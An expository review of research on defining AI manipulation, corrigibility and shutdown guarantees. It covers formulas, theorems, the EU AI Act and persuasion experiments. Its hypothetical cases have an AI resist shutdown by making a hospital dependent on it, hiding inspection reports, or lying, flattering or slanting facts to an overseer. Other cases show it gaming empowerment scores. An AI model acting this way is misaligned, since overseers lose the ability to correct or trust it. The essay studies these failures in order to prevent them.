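In 2024 Micah Carroll, the lead author of the earlier work on the four elements of manipulation, and colleagues published a general model of AI systems that can change people's preferences. In their model, the reward function, which scores the results of the agent's actions, represents what the person currently wants. The agent's actions can change this function as well as the state of the world, whereas the usual model of a learning agent keeps the function fixed. They showed that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways those people may not want.

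They then compared eight objectives for a system whose users' preferences can change, including scoring by the original preferences and by whatever preferences the user has at each moment. All eight either led to undesirable influence or made the system too cautious. They concluded that the problem may have no straightforward solution. Another objective might still work, but the holiday example suggests why simple ones run into trouble. Choosing one means deciding which preferences count before considering how those preferences came about.

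### Penalising every change of values

Harms tried to solve the problem by adding a penalty for changing people's values. He noticed that an AI trained only to increase a person's power, as he measures it, would have no objection to brainwashing. It could replace her values with different ones and then give her just as much power to pursue them. His formula for a good policy therefore has two parts:

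score = empowerment × similarity

*Empowerment* is how much more power the person has than she would if the AI did nothing. *Similarity* compares the values she is likely to have under the AI's policy with those she would likely have if it did nothing. It ranges from 1 for identical values to 0 for no overlap. Harms gives e⁻ᴰ as one possible formula, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of likely values.

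Suppose the listener has a 10% chance of coming to care deeply about pigs if the AI does nothing and a 50% chance if it tells him the stories. The similarity is then 0.6, so the AI loses 40% of its score. If it tells him only that the shop is closed, his plans change but his deeper values do not, and the similarity stays at 1. After Harms drew this distinction, Byrnes added a note saying he might have overstated how easily plain facts change what people want.

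However, the formula doesn't account for why someone's values changed. Harms's own example, a discussion of the history of philosophy, would also score 0.6 if it had the same effect on the listener. Harms says he knows of no better formula, and worries that an AI might brainwash people into unlearning what they learned from it.

He also gives a formula for manipulation itself:

manipulation = (1 + loss of power) ÷ similarity − 1

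If the AI causes no loss of power, both the stories and the philosophy discussion score 1 ÷ 0.6 − 1, or about 0.67. An AI that locked its overseer in a cupboard, reducing her power by 0.5 without affecting her values, would score 1.5 ÷ 1 − 1 = 0.5, although this is force, not manipulation. Harms intended the formula only for toy problems.

Using the AI's inaction as the baseline for people's values also causes trouble when others are trying to change those values. Suppose a cult has a 90% chance of converting the overseer if the AI does nothing, and the AI could reduce this to 10%. The similarity would fall to about 0.17, so the AI would be penalized far more for protecting her than for telling her about pigs. A critic pointed out that this would discourage the AI from protecting people even if they had asked it to. Harms agreed and added that the AI might even manipulate people on the cult's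 behalf, to give them the values they would have had if the AI had done nothing.

The baseline becomes even stranger over longer periods. If an AI did nothing, its developers would probably replace it with one that worked. If the replacement would have changed people's values, the original AI has a reason to change them in the same way to match the baseline.

Harms responds by comparing values only over short periods. Harms imagines a random event, with odds of one in 10³⁰, that could freeze the AI for a minute, and compares the person's values with what they would be if the AI froze now. This comparison would allow an AI to build her a fortress against the cult, because one minute of work makes almost no difference to what she values during that minute.

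With the short comparison, though, an AI could change someone's values with almost no penalty by doing it slowly. Suppose the AI raises the chance that the listener will care deeply about pigs from 10% to 50% in forty steps of one percentage point, and we compare each step only with the one before. The similarity is above 0.999 every time. Multiplying all forty together still gives about 0.99, compared with 0.6 when the AI makes the same change at once. Byrnes worries about this same kind of gradual drift.

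One commenter suggested giving each instruction a certain amount of approved influence. Someone who asks an AI to teach her philosophy expects to be affected by it, so the AI should influence her about as much as such lessons normally do. It should neither try to preserve all her opinions nor choose explanations that favour its own. Harms liked the idea but saw a way to abuse it. A propagandist might offer resources to any AI that gave its user certain values, and the AI could use its approved influence to do that instead of teaching philosophy. To prevent this, we would have to specify which kinds of influence belong to a philosophy lesson, as well as how much.

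### A score that rewards ruin

Harms later found a worse flaw, in the part of the formula that measures power. That part subtracts its own baseline, so an AI can raise its score by making that baseline worse.

For example, a restaurant has ten dishes, each equally likely to be a customer's favourite, and she values her favourite at 1 and everything else at 0. Harms's measure compares two imaginary situations. In the first, she orders as if she had someone else's taste, and we score the meal by that taste. In the second, she orders her own favourite, and we score the meal by an unrelated taste. Her power is the first score minus the second.

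If the AI serves whatever she orders, the first score is 1. The second is 0.1, because an unrelated taste matches hers one time in ten, so her power is 0.9.

Now suppose the AI can tell what she really likes. It serves her order unless the order matches her taste, in which case it wrecks the world, an outcome everyone values at −1. In the first situation, the borrowed taste happens to match her order one time in ten, so the score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. In the second, her order always matches her taste, so the score is −1. Her measured power is 0.8 − (−1) = 1.8, twice what it is when the AI obeys her. Real customers normally order what they like, so this AI would wreck the world almost every time.

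Harms included the subtraction so that a score of zero would mean having no power. He now advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything that represents human values. If he removed the subtracted part, an AI with ambiguous instructions might serve the most common values instead, perhaps by gathering power for itself until the ambiguity was cleared up. He recommends discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale, although he still thinks corrigibility is the most promising goal.

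Non-obstruction is safer in this respect if we compare the AI with a world where it was never turned on, because the AI cannot change what would have happened in that world. But Turner says that the condition should strictly hold the whole time the AI is running. If this means comparing the AI at each moment with switching it off at that moment, the AI can pass by making shutdown more harmful. For example, if it made a hospital dependent on it, switching it off would do more harm, so every later test would be easier to pass.

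Collman describes a similar case with two AIs. A non-obstructive AI lets someone build a second AI, which commits the world to a narrow goal, and people cannot undo the commitment. The first AI still could, but doing so would now make people worse off as measured by that goal. To remain non-obstructive, it must therefore either protect the commitment or shut down.

### What the AI has to know about people's values

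Armstrong observes, and Turner accepts, that the strongest protection against manipulation requires knowledge of human values. This applies to all these measures. The overseer's decision about shutdown, for example, depends largely on how the AI begins the conversation. If each opening leads her to the same decision whatever her goal, each will serve her badly under at least one goal. The AI needs to say something that will lead her to keep it running if that suits her goal and to shut it down if it doesn't. To find it, the AI must understand how her goals, beliefs and decisions are connected.

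Non-obstruction does not require the AI to know the person's actual goal, but it does require a good idea of pol, the function that takes a goal and gives the behaviour that would follow. One commenter suspects that the definition depends mostly on pol. Inverted, pol takes the behaviour we observe and gives a set of goals that could explain it, which is already a way of inferring what someone values. The AI then tries to leave the person no worse off for any of those goals.

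Turner's easier option is meant to avoid such inference by having the AI make people more capable, for example by giving them a lot of money and then turning itself off. He expects this to help unless people are more often irrational than rational. Collman replies with a case in which it backfires. A town wants to lower the level of its river, but its planning software drops a minus sign and produces plans to raise it. The more money the town has, the higher the river gets. The AI should tell the town to check its software, which requires noticing that the town's actions do not match what it wants. Turner answers that he never claimed money would help everyone, and that it probably would help in most places. But people most need advice in cases like the town's.

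Harms faced a similar complaint about his own work. A critic had thought corrigibility would spare developers from having to understand human values, and was disappointed to find that it depended on the unsolved problem of defining what it means to manipulate those values. Harms answered that developers need not work out human values in advance, although the machine must understand them at least roughly to avoid disrupting them. This is still a considerable advantage because nobody has to write the values down, but it leaves the problem of checking that the machine has understood them correctly. For training, Harms trusts people's ability to recognise bad behaviour in specific cases more than any equation, and would start with examples that nobody disputes. The critic fears that a collection of examples would mix several ideas of manipulation, and that luck would determine which one the AI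 learned.

The indirect approach therefore avoids some of the judgments that a direct definition requires, but not all of them. In the shoe shop, shoppers' tastes are fixed and nobody disputes how well they would have done alone, so we can tell without deciding which sales techniques are fair that selling everyone blue shoes leaves most of them worse off. We still need such judgments when we have to choose a baseline or a margin, and they matter most when a conversation changes what someone wants. We cannot say whether the pig stories made the listener worse off until we choose which of his goals to count, and that choice largely determines whether the stories were counsel or manipulation.

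## What each definition guarantees about safety

A developer who can't say whether the pig stories were manipulative may still want a narrower guarantee, such as one about the decision to switch an AI off. Carey and Everitt prove a theorem about obedient AI and vigilant overseers that provides this guarantee without defining manipulation.

### A chatbot with four policies

Their example is the chatbot whose developers reward it for keeping people in conversation. Half its users like talking to it and half do not. A user gets 1 if she likes the conversation and it continues, −1 if she dislikes it and it continues, and 0 if it stops. Left to herself, she asks the chatbot to stop exactly when she dislikes it. In symbols:

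h = m ⊕ l

u = s × (2l − 1)

Here l is 1 if she likes the chatbot and 0 if she doesn't, m is 1 if the chatbot manipulates her, h is 1 if she asks it to carry on and 0 if she asks it to stop, s is 1 if it carries on, and u is her payoff. The ⊕ means manipulation reverses her request, so users who dislike the chatbot ask it to carry on and users who like it ask it to stop.

The chatbot can manipulate her or not, and can follow her request or not. Four of its possible policies are enough to show what can go wrong.

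| What the chatbot does | Payoff if she likes it | Payoff if she dislikes it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone and obeys | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leaves her alone and always carries on | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Manipulates her and obeys | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Manipulates her and does the opposite of what she asks | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The worst of these chatbots obeys its users, so obedience alone does not protect them. The chatbot that manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they ask leaves them as well off as the honest one does, so an evaluator who looked only at payoffs could not tell the two apart.

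### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call an AI *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions.

- *Obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the person asks for shutdown, the AI shuts down with certainty, along with any helper systems it has built. The "do" means that we set her request to "stop" whatever she would otherwise have asked, so the condition also covers requests she would never actually make.
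- *Vigilance*: if E[U | what she knows] < E[U after shutdown | what she knows], then H = 0. She asks for shutdown whenever, given her information, letting the AI continue would be worse for her. She may also ask when she doesn't need to.
- *Caution*: E[U after shutdown] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down would leave her no worse off than a neutral level, which we set at 0.

To see why these are enough, suppose an overseer reads a daily inspection report on her AI. Nine in ten reports are clean, and one in ten reveals a fault. Letting the AI continue is worth 10 to her if the report is clean and −100 if it reveals a fault. Shutting it down is worth 0.

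1. Sort her situations by whether, given what she knows, continuing would be worse for her than a shutdown. Here it would be worse only after a report of a fault.
2. Where it would be worse, she asks for a shutdown because she is vigilant, and gets one because the AI is obedient. Her payoff is 0 instead of −100.
3. Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good for her as a shutdown. She gets 10 if she leaves the AI on, or 0 if she stops it out of excessive care.
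4. In every situation, then, she does at least as well as if the AI had shut down. If she stops it only after a fault, her expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.
5. Because the AI is cautious, a shutdown is worth at least 0 in expectation. Her expected value is therefore at least 0 too.

Her expected value falls to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 if the AI ignores her requests, which obedience prevents, or talks her out of acting on the reports, which vigilance prevents.

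Caution rules out a case that these two conditions allow, in which an AI avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the AI takes over a hospital's power supply, so that shutting it down is now worth −120. After a report of a fault, continuing is worth −100, so a vigilant overseer leaves the AI on. Her expected value is −1 again, although the AI would have obeyed her and she judged correctly.

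### Testing the guarantee with other values

Carey and Everitt also adapt non-obstruction to this setting. They imagine changing what a person values, together with how she behaves as a result. A user who came to like the chatbot, for example, might no longer ask it to stop. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of such changes if, after each of them, she does at least as well with the AI as she would if it shut down. Their theorem is that

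an AI is obedient and keeps the person vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under all vigilance-preserving interventions.

An intervention is one of these changes to her values and behaviour. It preserves vigilance if she remains vigilant wherever she was vigilant before. Without this restriction, the theorem would also cover a person who stopped paying attention when her values changed, and even a perfectly obedient AI could harm her if she never asked it to stop.

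The word "all" distinguishes the two chatbots that serve their users equally well. Suppose, as Carey and Everitt suggest, that a user only wants the chatbot to obey her. She gets 1 if it continues at her request, −1 if it continues against her request, and 0 if it stops. The honest chatbot is still worth 0.5 to her. The chatbot that does the opposite of what she asks continues only when she has told it to stop, so it is worth −0.5, and she would be better off if it shut down.

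The chatbot that always continues the conversation passes this test, with an expected value of 0. But for a user to whom an unwanted conversation is worth −2 instead of −1, the expected value would be (1 − 2) ÷ 2 = −0.5. Any short list of alternative values is likely to miss some way a chatbot can fail.

The proof uses this freedom. Suppose an AI would ignore a stop request in one situation in a million. We can imagine a person who makes the request in that situation and loses 100 million if the AI ignores it. Her expected loss is 100, which outweighs any ordinary benefit, and we could make it as large as we liked. So a single lapse makes the AI obstructive for somebody. This is why the conditions require certainty, and why measuring effects on one person with one set of values guarantees so little about who is in control.

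Non-obstruction is still weaker than shutdown instructability because it does not require caution. The AI that runs the hospital's power satisfies non-obstruction, since −1 is better than −120.

*Shutdown alignment*, an alternative that needs less supervision, means that the AI shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. The chatbot that reverses requests is aligned in this sense because it infers what each user wants and stops for those who dislike it, but its success depends on its model of them. If some users are immune to its manipulation, their requests are accurate but the chatbot still does the opposite. It stops for those who like it and continues for those who don't, giving immune users an expected value of −0.5. The honest chatbot gives them 0.5, as it does everyone else.

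Carey and Everitt prove that in some circumstances, an AI that is unsure what a person values cannot be aligned in this way without her help. Their result roughly covers a cautious AI that controls whether it shuts down and sometimes stays on. If this AI can never rule out that shutting down would be better for her after she requests it or her vigilance lapses, it must keep her vigilant and obey her requests. An honest overseer is then its only reliable source of information. The danger comes from an AI that is wrongly confident. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, an AI infers what a person values by watching her and then helps her get it, but it may ignore her instructions if it starts with the wrong assumptions about her.

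### What a shutdown-instructable AI may still do

The guarantee covers only the decision about whether to shut the AI down. Carey and Everitt point out that an AI could meet all three conditions and still influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions about anything other than shutdown, provided it did enough good to compensate. Their example is an AI that cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant overseer leaves this AI on if the cure benefits her by 100 units and the extra computing power harms her by 30. The AI that gave every customer blue shoes and a generous gift worked the same way. An AI might even manipulate a careless overseer into vigilance, perhaps by frightening her until she reads her reports.

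They also say that a cautious AI that keeps its overseer vigilant cannot avoid shutdown by threatening her, deceiving her or withholding information. The definition seems more permissive about withheld information, because whether she counts as vigilant depends on what she knows. Suppose the AI hides every inspection report. Continuing is then worth −1 on average, so a vigilant overseer switches the AI off each day, and the AI gains nothing by hiding the reports. But if the harm from a fault were 80 instead of 100, continuing would be worth 9 − 8 = 1 on average, and she could leave the AI on while remaining vigilant. By hiding the reports, the AI would have prevented every shutdown and reduced her expected value from 9 to 1. The theorem would still hold, because it guarantees only that she does better than she would with a shutdown.

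Whether the conditions hold also depends on the person. An AI that keeps an experienced engineer vigilant might easily mislead a tired one, so Carey and Everitt treat instructability as a joint property of an AI and a particular human.

Evaluators can check obedience from behaviour alone by sending stop requests in many situations, including ones where nobody would normally send them. Vigilance and caution are harder to check because both definitions include what is actually good for the person. Carey and Everitt list methods that might come close to achieving them without a full account of the person's values. Other AI systems could debate the merits of a plan in front of her, developers could train the AI to spell out its plan's consequences, and tools for inspecting its internals could help detect lies. Attainable utility preservation could make the AI more cautious. Carey and Everitt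 expect some of these methods to fall short because the theorem requires vigilance to hold with certainty.

Even if an AI obeys commands to shut down, someone has to define what shutting down means. Cutting the power could be dangerous if the AI controls an electricity network, and useless if it has already handed its work to other systems.

### A proof that assumes a vigilant overseer

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi gives an AI five separate scores in order of priority. They reward it for waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and, last, doing its task. He restates the 2015 requirements for corrigibility as five conditions, with no separate condition against manipulation.

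Truthfulness provides some of the same protection as that clause. The AI scores +1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise. If the weights are 6 for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding irreversible changes and 1 for the task, with task scores between −1 and 1, a lie loses the AI 12 points. The lie could gain it at most 5 points by improving its score for irreversible changes and 2 by improving its task score, so lying always lowers its total score. Nayebi argues that truthfulness also keeps the AI from talking people into a shutdown for false reasons.

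But the score checks each sentence separately, so the AI that knows ten true considerations about a shutdown and mentions only the three in its favour still scores +1. Once the higher scores are at their maximum, the AI chooses what to do based on the task score. If some true messages make the overseer more likely to let it act, and acting improves the task score, the AI has a reason to choose those messages. The score for avoiding irreversible changes would discourage this only if the choice of message affected something that score protects.

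Nayebi also uses Carey and Everitt's result to prove that an AI with these scores is at least neutral for the human in expectation. Their version requires the AI to keep the human vigilant, whereas his proof assumes that she is vigilant, whatever the AI has told her. He then shows that if developers have learned the scores imperfectly, the probability of failure stays below a constant times the size of the errors. In the single-step version, an AI fails if it lies, does not wait for the human, or reduces its score for avoiding irreversible changes, but not if it gives her a slanted selection of true statements.

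### Maximising human power

Non-obstruction prevents an AI from reducing what people can do. Other researchers want AI to increase it as much as possible. Jacob Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that nearly all people would like more wealth, health and power, at least as options, whatever else they value. An AI could then help them without a detailed model of their values.

The classic measure of *empowerment*, from 2005, is the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to the later state of the world, or how much her choices can determine what happens. Assistants usually infer a person's goal from her actions and help with it, which goes badly if they infer the wrong one. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020) adds human empowerment to the assistant's reward. This method succeeded in a user study in which people shared control of a simulated system with an assistant.

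Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power by the goals themselves:

power = log₂ ( sum over possible goals g of V(g)^ζ )

V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if it were her goal, given her limited rationality and what the AI will actually do. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2, or 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, and so has a 50% chance of reaching any one of four possible results, has log₂ (4 × 0.25), or 0 bits.

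In the shoe shop, unaided shoppers get the colour they want 80% of the time, so their power is log₂(3 × 0.64), or about 0.94 bits. Their power falls to 0 when the AI sells everyone blue shoes, and the gift doesn't restore it if their goals concern only shoe colour. If the AI improves the lighting so that everyone reliably gets the colour they want, power rises to 1.58 bits. The formula matches most people's judgment in these cases.

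Heitzig and Potham's AI forms no beliefs about what people actually want. It assumes that they expect the worst of it unless it has committed to behaving better, so it gains by making commitments, such as labelling its buttons properly or promising to respond to certain spoken commands. The overall score also penalises unequal power. In one version, the penalty grows with the sum of 1 ÷ 2^power over everyone. Two people with 2 bits each contribute 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while one person with 4 bits and another with none contribute about 1.06, so the AI prefers equal shares. Heitzig and Potham intend the objective to make an AI follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. In what they call a cautious assessment, they say it might be safer than having an AI pursue people's utility directly.

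The formula permits manipulation that increases power. Suppose the resident who halves every flood forecast he hears has four possible goals, and would achieve any of them with probability 0.9 if he prepared properly for the flood and 0.7 if he underestimated it. His power is then about 1.70 bits if the AI exaggerates and 0.97 bits if it tells the truth. The commitments may help. If the AI credibly promised accurate forecasts, he might stop halving them, and the AI would then gain nothing by exaggerating. But if he kept halving them, the AI would still do better by lying.

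The formula also does not depend on which goal a person has. If an AI made someone devoted to its maker but left her just as able to achieve every other goal she might have had, her measured power would stay the same. Harms noticed the same gap in his own measure and added a penalty for changing people's values.

Maximising a person's long-term power can give an AI a reason to change what that person wants. The man with the holiday savings has more options while he keeps the money, so the AI has a reason to talk him out of both the holiday and the donation. Critics of Cannell's essay objected that people want to spend their options, not just accumulate them. He answered that empowerment stands in for only the long-term part of what people value, which is why his title says "almost". Developers would have to model short-term enjoyment separately, which he expects to be much easier. But then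 the developers, or the AI, must decide how much of his savings the man may reasonably spend.

Restricting a person's options can also increase their long-term power. Someone who commits never to try an addictive drug gives up one option and protects many others. An AI that maximised her power would favour that commitment, but its objective alone would give it no reason to explain the risks rather than frighten her.

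### What optimisation does to each definition

A developer who trains a system on one of these definitions also needs to know how the system can improve its score without becoming safer, since the definitions fail in different ways.

Suppose an AI wants its overseer to leave it on. Lying works 90% of the time, flattery 80%, a slanted choice of facts 70% and a balanced explanation 60%. If the developers forbid lying, the AI flatters the overseer, and if they also forbid flattery, it slants the facts. It gives the balanced explanation only once they have forbidden everything that works better, including techniques nobody has thought of. Researchers call this the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem, and Byrnes compares it to his worry about drifting social norms. A list of forbidden techniques is still useful for checking transcripts, and each ban makes the AI somewhat less persuasive. Removing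 the AI's incentive to influence the overseer's decision, as the indifference methods try to do, would end the search for substitutes, but the AI could still influence her by accident.

A measure of effects has no list of techniques for an AI to get around, but it lets the AI offset the harm from manipulation with benefits. If an AI provides benefits worth 100 to someone, it can do her up to 100 worth of harm by manipulating her and still pass a no-loss test. A more capable AI that provides benefits worth 1,000 can do ten times as much harm and still pass. Checking every possible goal separately makes this harder, since the AI has to offset the harm under each one, but an AI that can cure cancer may be able to do that.

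Such a measure is also only as accurate as the AI's model of people. An AI that compares thousands of policies by their predicted effects will tend to choose one whose effects it has overestimated, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the prize is worth. The chatbot that reversed every request looked as good as the honest one until some of its users turned out to be immune.

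Rules that rely on someone's judgment, including most tests of endorsement, give the AI a reason to influence the judge. Suppose an AI gets one point for each proposal its supervisor approves, and she approves 60 of every 100. A conversation she dislikes could lose it one point but make her lenient enough to approve 80 of the next 100, for a net gain of 19 points. Developers could prevent this by scoring each action only on her immediate reaction, or by using a record of her earlier judgments that the AI can't affect. But an old record may not help in judging a new kind of influence, and a system trained to predict her reactions may find messages that it wrongly expects her to approve.

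Developers can also limit how hard the AI searches. Heitzig and Potham do this with *soft maximisation*, in which the AI usually picks good actions but doesn't always pick the best. All its scores are negative, and it chooses each action with a probability proportional to

(−score)^(−β)

where a larger β means a harder search. Recall the AI with 9,501 ways of presenting the future that its user would allow, one of which would unfairly win her over to ponies. Suppose it scores that one at −1 and each of the others at −2. An AI that always maximised its score would choose the unfair presentation every time. With β at 2, a soft maximiser chooses it about once in 2,400 conversations. With β at 20, it chooses it 99% of the time. A gentle search therefore gives some protection even when the definition has a gap, but it also makes the AI worse at finding the best honest explanation.

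## How laws, developers and experiments define and measure manipulation

Legislators and AI companies have had to write rules about manipulation without an agreed definition. Most of their rules combine direct criteria with criteria based on effects, and recent experiments show how poorly the two can match.

### The European Union's ban

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems. Article 5(1)(a), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, sets five conditions for this prohibition.

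1. The system uses subliminal techniques that work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its objective or its effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
3. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

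The condition about techniques is a direct but incomplete definition, since it uses the word "manipulative" to describe what the law forbids. The conditions about a changed decision and significant harm are indirect because they compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, as non-obstruction does. The condition about informed decisions falls between direct and indirect, because it concerns a person's ability to decide but not how well she can pursue her goals.

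The original proposal for the Act covered only subliminal techniques that a system used *in order to* distort behaviour. The final text adds manipulative and deceptive techniques, and its words "or the effect" mean that regulators do not always have to prove an aim to distort behaviour. But "purposefully" still qualifies the manipulative techniques, so the question of machine intent remains.

The ban can cover an AI that invents a threat to frighten its overseer into leaving it on and then causes a serious accident at a hospital. The overseer herself need not be hurt, because harm to other people counts. The ban would not cover the shop where every customer left with blue shoes and a generous gift, however dishonest the sales talk, because nobody suffered significant harm. It probably also would not cover the case of the man who gave his holiday savings to an animal charity after hearing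 true stories about pigs. Requiring significant harm lets a court avoid most of the hard cases, which is reasonable for a prohibition but gives developers little guidance about ordinary conversations.

The Act also needs a baseline. A decision that someone "would not have otherwise taken" could mean one she would not have taken without the AI, or one she would not have taken if the AI had been honest. For example, an AI might lie to keep an overseer from learning that a system is dangerous, so she leaves it on. If she would also have left it on without the AI, because she would not have known about the danger, then the lie changed her decision only if the baseline is an honest AI.

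The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain what "subliminal" means. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines treat subliminal techniques as inherently covert and able to bypass a person's rational defences, which resembles the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. But an explanatory passage in the Act extends the prohibition to cases where people know that a technique is subliminal and still cannot resist it. Zaire would therefore not lose protection just because she understood exactly why she kept seeing advertisements for baby products. Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the guidelines are not binding, so courts may read the Act differently.

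Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, found a gap in a draft of the Act's ban on manipulation, which was worded much like the final version. The ban concerns behaviour, but an AI can change what people prefer long before they act on it. For example, a companion app might spend a year making a user contemptuous of her friends without prompting any particular decision. If she later cuts them off and suffers for it, a regulator would have to connect that decision with hundreds of conversations, none of which seemed to cause it. Franklin and colleagues wanted the Act to cover distorted preferences as well. That would close the gap, but regulators would then have to tell distorted preferences from ones that had merely changed.

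They also tried to define an informed decision, which they say requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence and the absence of manipulation. The last requirement makes the definition circular if we use it to interpret the ban, because we would have to recognise manipulation before we could tell whether someone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired.

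### What developers tell their models and what they test for

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, dating from July 2025. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, and it includes persuasion among the means, alongside deception and personalised targeting. Akbulut and colleagues observe that the Act and the code both define harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on when a model's abilities call for extra precautions. This threshold is also mostly about effects: a model reaches it by being able to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways reasonably expected to result in severe harm.

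The instructions developers write for their models are more direct. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It permits emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. Its rule of thumb is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has put more weight on aims. It forbids the assistant to pursue its own agenda by steering users, for example by concealing relevant facts or selectively emphasising some viewpoints.

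This division of labour makes sense because a company deciding whether to release a model wants to know how much damage it could do by any method. During a conversation, a model cannot see what the user will do next month, but it can check whether it is about to flatter her. OpenAI's rule would cover an AI that mentions only the three considerations in favour of leaving it on, if it chose them to serve an agenda. Anthropic's test for emotional appeals works well for an invented emergency, but less well for the pig stories, where people disagree about whether the emotion is accurate. Developers also train models to follow these instructions, which again raises the problem of manipulation that graders fail to recognise.

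### Counting techniques and measuring effects

Akbulut and colleagues measured techniques and effects in the same conversations. They define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. On their view, this wrongs the person whether or not it works, and any harmful result is a separate matter. They went beyond the legal emphasis on outcomes because researchers cannot ethically cause participants significant harm, and because a model's behaviour can be observed more reliably than its consequences before release.

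The team tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, with participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, divided a sum between a safe and a risky investment, or chose between two food supplements. Some then read cards, while others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told one version of the model to use specific manipulative techniques. They gave the other only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could back it with part of their bonus payment, for instance by donating to a campaign or buying a trial of the supplement. The campaigns and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

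An automated judge searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, exaggerated fear, false promises, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. The other rows of the table cover people who initially opposed the position that the cards or the model favoured, and give the share who changed sides.

| | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
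|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a manipulative technique (policy) | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| People who changed sides on the policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| People who changed sides on the investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| People who changed sides on the supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, telling the AI to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, but the three-point difference in changed opinions could easily have been chance. So could the difference in how often people changed sides on investments. On supplements, the version told to manipulate did clearly better than the other, but the researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations.

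People were less likely to move in the model's direction in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to in those where it maligned another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations do not show that appealing to guilt backfires, because the model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also did not correct these results for the number of comparisons they made.

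The labels are uncertain. On clear examples, the automated judge agreed with experts about 95% of the time. On a harder set, mostly replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Experts also labeled some of the hard cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, agreement was 0.15 between experts and the automated judge and −0.046 between experts and laypeople. This fits Turner's complaint that the notion lacks crispness, but only for borderline cases, since agreement on clear examples was high. Applying some of the definitions also requires knowing the facts. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so a judge has to know how great the danger is.

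None of the eight techniques covers a slanted choice of true facts. The researchers told both versions of the model to argue for one side, and the cards favoured one side too. The baseline was therefore one-sided, and a comparison with balanced information might have given different results. The cards about supplements were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews from a focus group. Their persuasiveness may help explain why the model did so poorly against them.

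Results also varied with the participants. In most comparisons, people in India responded differently from people in Britain and the United States. When the researchers replaced participants with language models simulating users, the rate of manipulative replies on policy rose to 64.5% for the version told to manipulate and 22.3% for the other version. A test that uses simulated users to save money may therefore misjudge how often a model manipulates real ones.

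### When a large effect is not evidence of manipulation

Even if the frequency of techniques is a poor guide to effects, developers may not be able to identify manipulation from effects alone, because a very persuasive model may not be a manipulative one. The best evidence for this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

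The AI systems moved opinions about 14 points further than a neutral chat did, compared with about 8 points for the debaters and 7 for the fundraisers, even though the researchers had offered prizes of up to £1,000 and paid the debaters to prepare. In the first two studies, the researchers estimated individual effects for 275 human persuaders, and none was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

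The researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information, and information seems to explain most of their advantage. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to a debater's length and speed, it made about 12 and lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

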